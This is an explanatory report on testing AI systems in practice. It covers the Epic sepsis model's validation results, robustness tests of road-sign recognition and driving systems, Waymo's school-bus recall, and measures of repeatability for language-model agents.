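*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

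Scaled down to a ward that treats 1,000 patients, the results look like this.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff using the model would check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Checking patients at random would take about 15, so the model was only modestly better than chance. The figure of eight applies only if staff check each patient once. If they responded to every score above the threshold to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would make 109 checks per case, Healthcare Innovation reported.

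Many of the correct alerts would have added little, because 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped the other 183, who make up about one in 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

The model also performed poorly at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The model flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Researchers at Northwell Health later combined the published validations of several Epic models and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget.

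### Epic's reply

Epic argued that the Michigan researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It would, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would then miss more. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and the AUROC of 0.63 measures performance across all thresholds.

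The company also pointed out that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who would otherwise have gone without timely treatment. This is a better argument, because if a check takes five minutes, 38 checks take just over three hours, and some hospitals might gladly spend that time for a chance to treat one patient with sepsis sooner.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan definition relied mainly on clinical criteria, such as signs of inflammation and organ failure.

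The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's newer model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. Under three standard definitions, there were 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 sepsis cases, and the model's AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94. The patients and scores were the same each time, so the definition alone changed the AUROC by up to 0.09. If the older model is equally sensitive to the definition, this could explain much, but probably not all, of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

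### Different patients and different records

Distribution shift is another likely cause. The original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within hospitals. The newer model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive care patients already have abnormal readings, so those developing sepsis stand out less. A hospital with a large intensive care unit can therefore get a worse overall result from the same model.

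A hospital's patients can also change over time. Michigan Medicine reported that when Covid-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

Recording habits also differ between hospitals, and the model can use only what staff have entered. For the newer model, Epic advises disregarding scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet. Some hospitals draw and process blood faster than others. In a study of four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system, met the definition within that hour and before any blood count, so the model could give no usable warning for these patients.

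### Predictors that reflect what clinicians suspect

The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors may order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model's score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the problem. This effect, which researchers call label leakage, makes a model look accurate in a test without making it useful on a ward.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to measure the effect of changing which scores counted.

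| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. A hospital that counted every score would judge it excellent, although many of the alerts would come after the diagnosis. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

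Leakage doesn't account for the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because sepsis is harder to predict early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also slightly understate the Epic model's performance, because it uses each patient's highest score, and patients who never had such an order had their whole stay to reach a high one.

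### The revised model and local training

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and each health system trains it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four health systems that had just switched to the new version. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

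| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

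The new version of the Epic sepsis model performed better than the original everywhere the two were compared. On the same patients, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version's results were in line with Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86.

Hospitals can't copy each other's alert thresholds. Michigan would miss many more sepsis cases if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee a lower proportion of false alarms. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon because sepsis is less than a third as common among its patients.

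The table also leaves out patients who met the definition in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

Label leakage seems to be less of a problem than before. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. But at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Part of that drop may have occurred because the patients were sicker and therefore harder to tell apart.

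A few hours' warning may also be of limited use, because clinicians might already have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition on which Epic's new model is trained. The median warnings at Emory and MetroHealth were shorter than seven hours.

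### Results by patient group

The bias results are fairly reassuring. At Mass General Brigham, under the sepsis definition used in training, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black and Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients. It was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared age groups and found that performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major disparity beyond that.

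Two groups can have the same AUROC even if one has lower scores overall, and a single threshold will then miss a larger share of that group's sepsis cases. A hospital should therefore compare the share of sepsis cases flagged and the false positive rate for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

As in Amsterdam, the bias results depend on staff judgement. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The comparison therefore leaves out cases that staff overlooked, and these may be more common in some groups.

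### Testing the model before going live

A hospital can start by running the model on its own past records, which puts no patient at risk. If it trains the model locally, it should test on later patients. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained on visits from early 2023 and tested on visits from 2024. The main requirement is staff time, because analysts must match the hospital's records to the model's inputs, write the definition of sepsis as a database query, and check some cases by hand.

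A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to measure a true positive rate of 60% to within five percentage points either way. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, 4% of them with sepsis, would need about nine months of records. To measure the rate as precisely for a group that accounts for a tenth of its sepsis cases, it would need more than seven years of records.

Tests on old records can also make a model's warnings seem earlier than they could be on a ward. If a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the result arrives at 9:30, a careless test may give the model the result at 8:00.

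A silent trial avoids this problem. The model scores current patients, but clinicians don't see the scores. Mass General Brigham did this for over five months before considering whether to use the model. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21% of visits and 82% of sepsis cases, with about nine flagged visits for each true case. At a higher threshold, which caught 60% of cases, one alert in five would have been correct.

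A silent trial delays the alerts, so if the model works, some patients miss a useful warning in the meantime. The trial is also easiest to run before a hospital depends on alerts. The four health systems couldn't test both versions silently because their staff already relied on the original for patient care.

Silent trials can't show whether staff will respond to alerts or patients will benefit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that Epic has pointed to published improvements in patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting such a benefit from Epic's sepsis model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. They considered the study prone to bias, partly because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

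If the hospital starts using the model, it should set minimum performance levels in advance and review the model if it falls below them. It might require the model to flag at least 60% of sepsis cases overall and at least 50% in every large patient group, with at least one in five alerts correct. The hospital also needs someone with the authority to switch the alerts off, and a way to screen patients without them.

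Monthly accuracy figures are slow to show changes in performance. With 40 sepsis cases a month, a model that normally flags 60% of them will flag fewer than half in roughly one month out of fourteen by chance. The hospital can detect changes sooner by tracking the daily number of alerts and the share of patients with missing test results. A jump like the one during Covid-19 would show up within days, though staff would still have to find out whether the patients, the records or the model had changed.

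Monitoring results are harder to interpret once clinicians see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look correct. If prompt treatment prevents sepsis, a useful alert looks like a false alarm. Hospitals can reduce the problem by having doctors review a sample of cases without seeing the scores, but this takes clinical time.

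### How many hospitals test their models

In a government-funded survey from 2024, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had done so for bias (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
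|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

In the 2023 survey, 80% of hospitals had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 73% had tested at least some for bias. People often quote lower figures from this survey. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, for instance, reports 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, which probably cover only hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

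The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. A hospital that ran one quick check and one that ran a six-month silent trial could give the same answer. Respondents at 21% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for bias, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Three-quarters of hospitals said more than one person or committee was responsible for evaluation.

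*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) has since reported results from the 2025 survey, but these cover use rather than testing. In that survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their record system.

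Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models in 2024. Limited money and staff are probably part of the reason, but these hospitals also have fewer patients to test on. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together recorded 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need more than three years to collect 370. A small hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals if it also checked whether its own alert rate and missing data resembled theirs.

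## Driving systems: altered road signs and stopped school buses

A driving system faces unfamiliar conditions whenever the sun is low or snow covers a sign, much as the sepsis model did when it moved to another hospital. Developers can't wait for every such situation to happen before they test for it, so they simulate many of them with perturbations, such as blurring or darkening a photograph. A 2021 test of road-sign recognition used this method. The method has limits, though, and more recently robotaxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, drove past stopped school buses despite a strong overall safety record.

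### A perturbation test on German road signs

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two neural networks that identify road signs in photographs. Both were trained on 39,209 photographs of 43 kinds of German sign, and the larger network was also trained on a general image collection. On new photographs, the larger network was right 99.0% of the time and the smaller one 97.4%. Both were research models built with limited resources, and the researchers expected car makers' models to be more robust.

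The researchers started with the conditions in which a car's camera might operate. Signs can be tilted, damaged or partly hidden, the light changes with the hour and the weather, and the camera may be dirty or worn. They simulated these conditions by altering photographs, using changes such as rotation, blur, brightness and noise. They limited the strength of each change because a strong enough change alters the right answer. A sign tilted by 15 degrees still means the same thing, but an arrow turned by 90 degrees may not. For the same reason, they used mirror images only for signs whose meaning doesn't change when mirrored.

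A photograph counted as robust only if the network identified the sign correctly in every altered version within the limit. The robustness score was the share of robust photographs among those the network identified correctly before alteration.

The robustness score is a worst-case measure and can be much lower than average accuracy. Suppose a tester rotates 100 photographs to each of the 31 whole-degree angles from −15 to 15, and the network fails on ten of the photographs at two angles each. It is wrong in 20 of 3,100 trials, so its average accuracy is 99.4%, but its robustness score is 90%.

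Both networks scored at least 93.9% for rotation, for random noise and for changes in the brightness or hue of the whole image. They did much worse when some parts of the image became brighter and others darker, as on a sign half in shadow. They did very badly when the researchers added a sticker to the sign, and signs with stickers on them are common in cities.

The more accurate network was not always the more robust one. When the researchers allowed every pixel to change slightly and independently, about half the photographs were robust for the smaller network and almost none were for the larger one. Part of the reason may be that the larger network's images had about 87 times as many pixels, which gives a search for harmful changes many more values to alter.

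Combining changes caused failures that neither change caused alone. The robustness score was 94.7% for shifting the sign within the image, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for both together. The network therefore failed on 5.3% of photographs after shifting and 7.0% after rescaling, or at most 12.3% in total. It failed on 14.5% when the changes were combined, so it failed on at least 2.2% of photographs only under the combination.

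A single score also doesn't show how failures build up as the distortion gets stronger. Two networks could both score 90% for rotations up to 15 degrees, even if one gets slightly worse with every degree and the other fails suddenly at 14. Berghoff and colleagues suggest plotting robustness across the range of distortion strengths, then looking at the photographs the network gets wrong. In their tests, the weak spots included direct sunlight and very low brightness, and a developer could respond by adding more such images to the training data.

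### Testing some changes and proving something about all of them

A perfect score in a test like this means that the tester found no harmful change. A formal guarantee also covers the changes nobody tried. For a network f and an image x, it takes this form:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and ε is the most that any pixel may change.

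A toy network with two pixels shows how robustness can be proved. The pixels have brightness a and b, each from 0 to 1, and the network reports a stop sign whenever s = 3a − 2b − 0.4 is above zero. In one photograph, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so s is 0.6. If each brightness can change by at most ε, the most harmful change lowers a by ε and raises b by ε, which lowers s by 5ε. When ε is 0.1, s can't fall below 0.1, so this one calculation proves that no permitted change can alter the answer.

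If ε is 0.15, s can fall to −0.15 and the guarantee fails. But only about 2% of random changes within this limit alter the answer. A tester who tried 50 of them would have a 35% chance of finding no failure and wrongly calling the photograph robust.

Real networks have thousands of inputs and many layers, so the worst case is much harder to calculate. A common approach calculates the range of values each part of the network could produce and passes those ranges to the next layer. The ranges tend to become too wide. If a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, then a − a is always zero, but a program that treats each a as a separate range gets a result between −0.2 and 0.2. This approach may therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

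In 2021, according to Berghoff and colleagues, methods for proving robustness couldn't handle the large networks used in practice and mostly covered small pixel changes. Even image rotation was difficult. They warned that a proof could create a false sense of security, since a guarantee about small changes in brightness doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign.

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers neural network robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and describes a process in which an organisation states its robustness goals, plans and runs the tests, interprets the results, and continues if it hasn't met the goals. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including how to specify the property to prove and the range of inputs it must cover. Neither part sets a minimum score, so the organisation has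 to choose its own acceptance criterion.

### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

A network that works in computer-generated fog may still fail in real fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined 204 image-recognition models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied image collections helped in several cases but didn't close the gap.

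Later evidence is more favourable. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label each part of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. They compared the models' results on artificially altered photographs with those on photographs taken in bad weather or at night. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of results lined up perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

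| Artificial change | Natural condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy overall, but that seems too generous for anyone worried about a particular condition. The artificial test accounts for 75% of the variation between models for snow but only 7% for night (the squared correlations). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmark fog typically uses a simplified model of how air scatters light.

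The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Good models tend to do well on every test, which raises the correlations in the table. Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to artificial changes improves a model's results on natural changes beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

An artificial test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong system. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared programs that work out a vehicle's path from video. With simple changes to the whole image, DPVO was more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons. With changes that took account of the scene's depth or physical structure, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33. The study then combined pairs of changes to imitate rain, fog and evening light, and compared the results with real recordings. For rain and winter weather, the program that was more accurate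 in the artificial tests was also more accurate on the real recordings. For the evening, DROID-SLAM was more accurate by 5.5 metres in the artificial test, but DPVO was more accurate by 10.9 metres on the real drive. This is a small test, because each real condition had only one recording, on a different route.

In the same study, an older program, ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable path in 39 of 101 artificial tests. The two newer programs always returned a path, but it was often more than 100 metres off. A car can switch to other sensors when its tracking stops, but it may steer using a wrong position that the program presents as correct.

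Even a good test of the vision system may not predict how the car will drive. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied 72 changes to camera and laser data. They tested the changes first on recordings and then, using only those that ran fast enough, on live data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. On the recordings, artificial raindrops caused an average steering error more than three times as large as glass-like blur did. On the street, the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops but oversteered and failed at the three strongest levels of blur.

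Part of the explanation is that errors on a real drive affect what happens next. A small steering error moves the car, which changes what the camera sees, and the next steering command starts from a worse position. In the laser tests, one kind of noise left 96% of detections intact, but the car failed at every strength of that noise. The researchers saw parked cars disappear from the system's view for a few frames, which could be enough to cause a collision.

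Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera system on artificially altered images, after which it drove better in real rain and glare, and no worse in ordinary conditions. This suggests that some robustness carries over from altered images to real roads, but they tested it on only one short street. Artificial changes are a cheap way to find weaknesses and sometimes to repair them, but a developer should test the final system on the road before accepting the residual risk.

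### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

None of the changes in these studies would have exposed the fault in Waymo's cars, because the cars often detected the school bus and stopped, but then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

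The rule against blocking buses had caused no such trouble before and, like the shifted and rescaled road signs, failed only in combination with something else. A July test of school-bus encounters would also have been out of date by September, although nobody had meant to change how the cars behaved around buses.

On September 22, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

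The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a correction on every affected car between November 5 and 17. The recall it filed on December 10 covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to come in for repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

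The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. On November 24, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In risk assessment terms, the district wanted Waymo to avoid the risk until there was evidence that the correction worked. The safety researcher Phil Koopman made a similar case based on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a developer intends its system to work safely. A developer that excludes blizzards from this domain can also exclude certain streets or hours. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accused Waymo of putting its operations ahead of safety.

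### Violations after the correction

By mid-January 2026, Austin's count had reached 24, and the district was still asking for the pause, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, then opened its own investigation.

The NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe an incident on January 12 whose immediate cause was a human assistant's answer. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in clear weather and sent a query to the assistant, in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus during that stop.

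This car could have passed a robustness test of its software alone, because it stopped and sent a sensible question to a remote assistant. Waymo's safety also depended on the assistant answering correctly, just as the British police relied on operators to reject false matches. Testing the whole system would mean sending assistants recorded school-bus scenes, mixed with ordinary ones, and measuring how often they answer wrongly.

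The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It hasn't yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

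The timing of the incidents doesn't prove that Waymo's correction had no effect, although it looks bad for the company. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, much less time than has passed since. If there were ten incidents a month for two months and then three a month for eight months, 24 of the 44 would come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. A fair comparison needs the number of school-bus encounters in each period as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents a month would still be hard to defend, because the law on stopping for school buses is clear and the situation is easy to foresee.

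Like stopped school buses, closed ramps and construction zones on freeways are foreseeable. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software could fail to recognise these ramps and zones, and some cars had driven into them (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

### A good average and a rare failure

Waymo's overall record is strong. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 80% fewer causing any injury over nearly 100 million driverless miles in four cities (company data, reported in Highways News, *Waymo robotaxis involved in 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven cars*). A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians (Harvey, 2025, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*).

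These figures are compatible with the school-bus violations. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 15 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. None involved a collision, so none affected the crash statistics. A crash rate averaged over every mile mostly reflects ordinary driving, so a serious weakness in a rare situation hardly changes it until someone gets hurt.

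According to Education Week (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. The five human drivers on January 12 make the comparison with human drivers plausible, but one bus stop is too little evidence to establish it. It is still unclear how much evidence a claim about school buses would need.

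Suppose the fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week. The 12 citations would then represent about one violation in 1,800 encounters, or a higher rate if some violations went uncited. A developer that tested 300 random encounters before releasing the software would have had only a 15% chance of seeing a violation. By the 3/n rule, 300 encounters without a violation would show only that the violation rate was probably below 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 30 violations a week.

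| Claim about the violation rate | Encounters needed without a violation | Time at 3,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| Below 1 in 1,800 | 5,400 | About 2 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 weeks |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Nearly 2 years |

On these assumptions, Waymo could have gathered useful evidence about its correction within weeks if it could detect every violation. The last claim is much harder to support. Waymo will probably update its software many times in two years, and the August release showed that an update can undo earlier results.

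The encounters must also include the situation that causes the failure. If a car appears to be blocking the bus in only one encounter out of 50, then 30,000 encounters include about 600 such cases, which can only show that the failure rate in that situation is below about 0.5%. A developer can get more evidence from the same effort by recreating the situation in simulation and on a test track, varying the bus's angle and the surrounding traffic. The developer can then repeat those tests before every release, including releases unrelated to school buses.

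## Repeating and rewording tasks: reliability tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, can change its behaviour without a software update. It may refund one customer and refuse another who made the same request. It may also act differently if a customer words the request another way, or if a booking system it uses starts returning dates in a new format.

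Setting the temperature to zero, as in some of the name-swap tests, removes the deliberate randomness, but answers can still differ. This is partly because rounding errors in the model's arithmetic depend on how many other requests the server is handling. An agent works in many steps, so a small early difference can lead to a different action at the end.

If an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in a single run, the company has to repeat the tasks to find out whether the agent would fail the same ten again or a different ten.

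### Every attempt or at least one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions hidden from the agent, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow the company's written policy and change the order database. A program then compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

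The test repeats each task and estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k. Research on coding more often uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has a 90% chance on every attempt and the attempts are independent, the two measures for eight attempts are:

all eight succeed: 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%

The right measure of reliability depends on whether someone can check the results before they take effect. A programmer can generate eight versions of a program, test them and keep one that works, so one success is enough. An airline can't process a refund eight times and keep the best result, so it needs an agent that succeeds every time. The two success rates differ widely even for good models. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least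 once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

To estimate these chances for one task, a tester runs it n times and counts the successes, c. The chance that k attempts all succeed is the number of ways to pick k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the chance that two attempts both succeed is 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 96%. The tester then averages both figures over all tasks.

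### Why attempts on the same task are not independent

Some tasks are harder than others, so an agent that has failed a task is more likely than usual to fail it again. Two hypothetical agents, each with an average accuracy of 90%, show how much this matters.

| | Chance on each task | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% on every task | 43% | Almost 100% |
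| Agent B | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions, such as a task's difficulty or a common prompt, raise the chance that all of an agent's attempts at a task succeed and lower the chance that at least one does, compared with independent attempts. A company therefore can't work out either figure from an agent's average accuracy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) instead calculates the chance for each task before averaging.

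The difference shows up clearly in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each audit task eight times. The fourth column is a calculation from the second.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | All eight succeed | All eight, if independent | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 0.1% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% | 76% |
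| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 7% | Below 0.1% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | Below 0.1% | 44% |

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 44% of the tasks and never on 13%. On the other 43%, the result varied between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much less accurate than GPT-5.6 Terra but succeeded every time on more tasks.

If eight customers each bring a randomly chosen request, the simple calculation holds, and agents A and B each have a 43% chance of serving all eight correctly. The agents differ in which customers get the wrong result. Agent B always fails on the same requests, so the company can find them and send them to staff. If those requests come mostly from one group of customers, the failure is also a bias. Agent A can fail any customer, but a second attempt will usually work, provided someone notices that the first one failed.

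### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that repeated success is only one part of reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car making.

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, cost |
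| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Failed tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining them |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences? | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors.) Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

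For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, outcome consistency is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because it is consistently wrong, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The robustness measures divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

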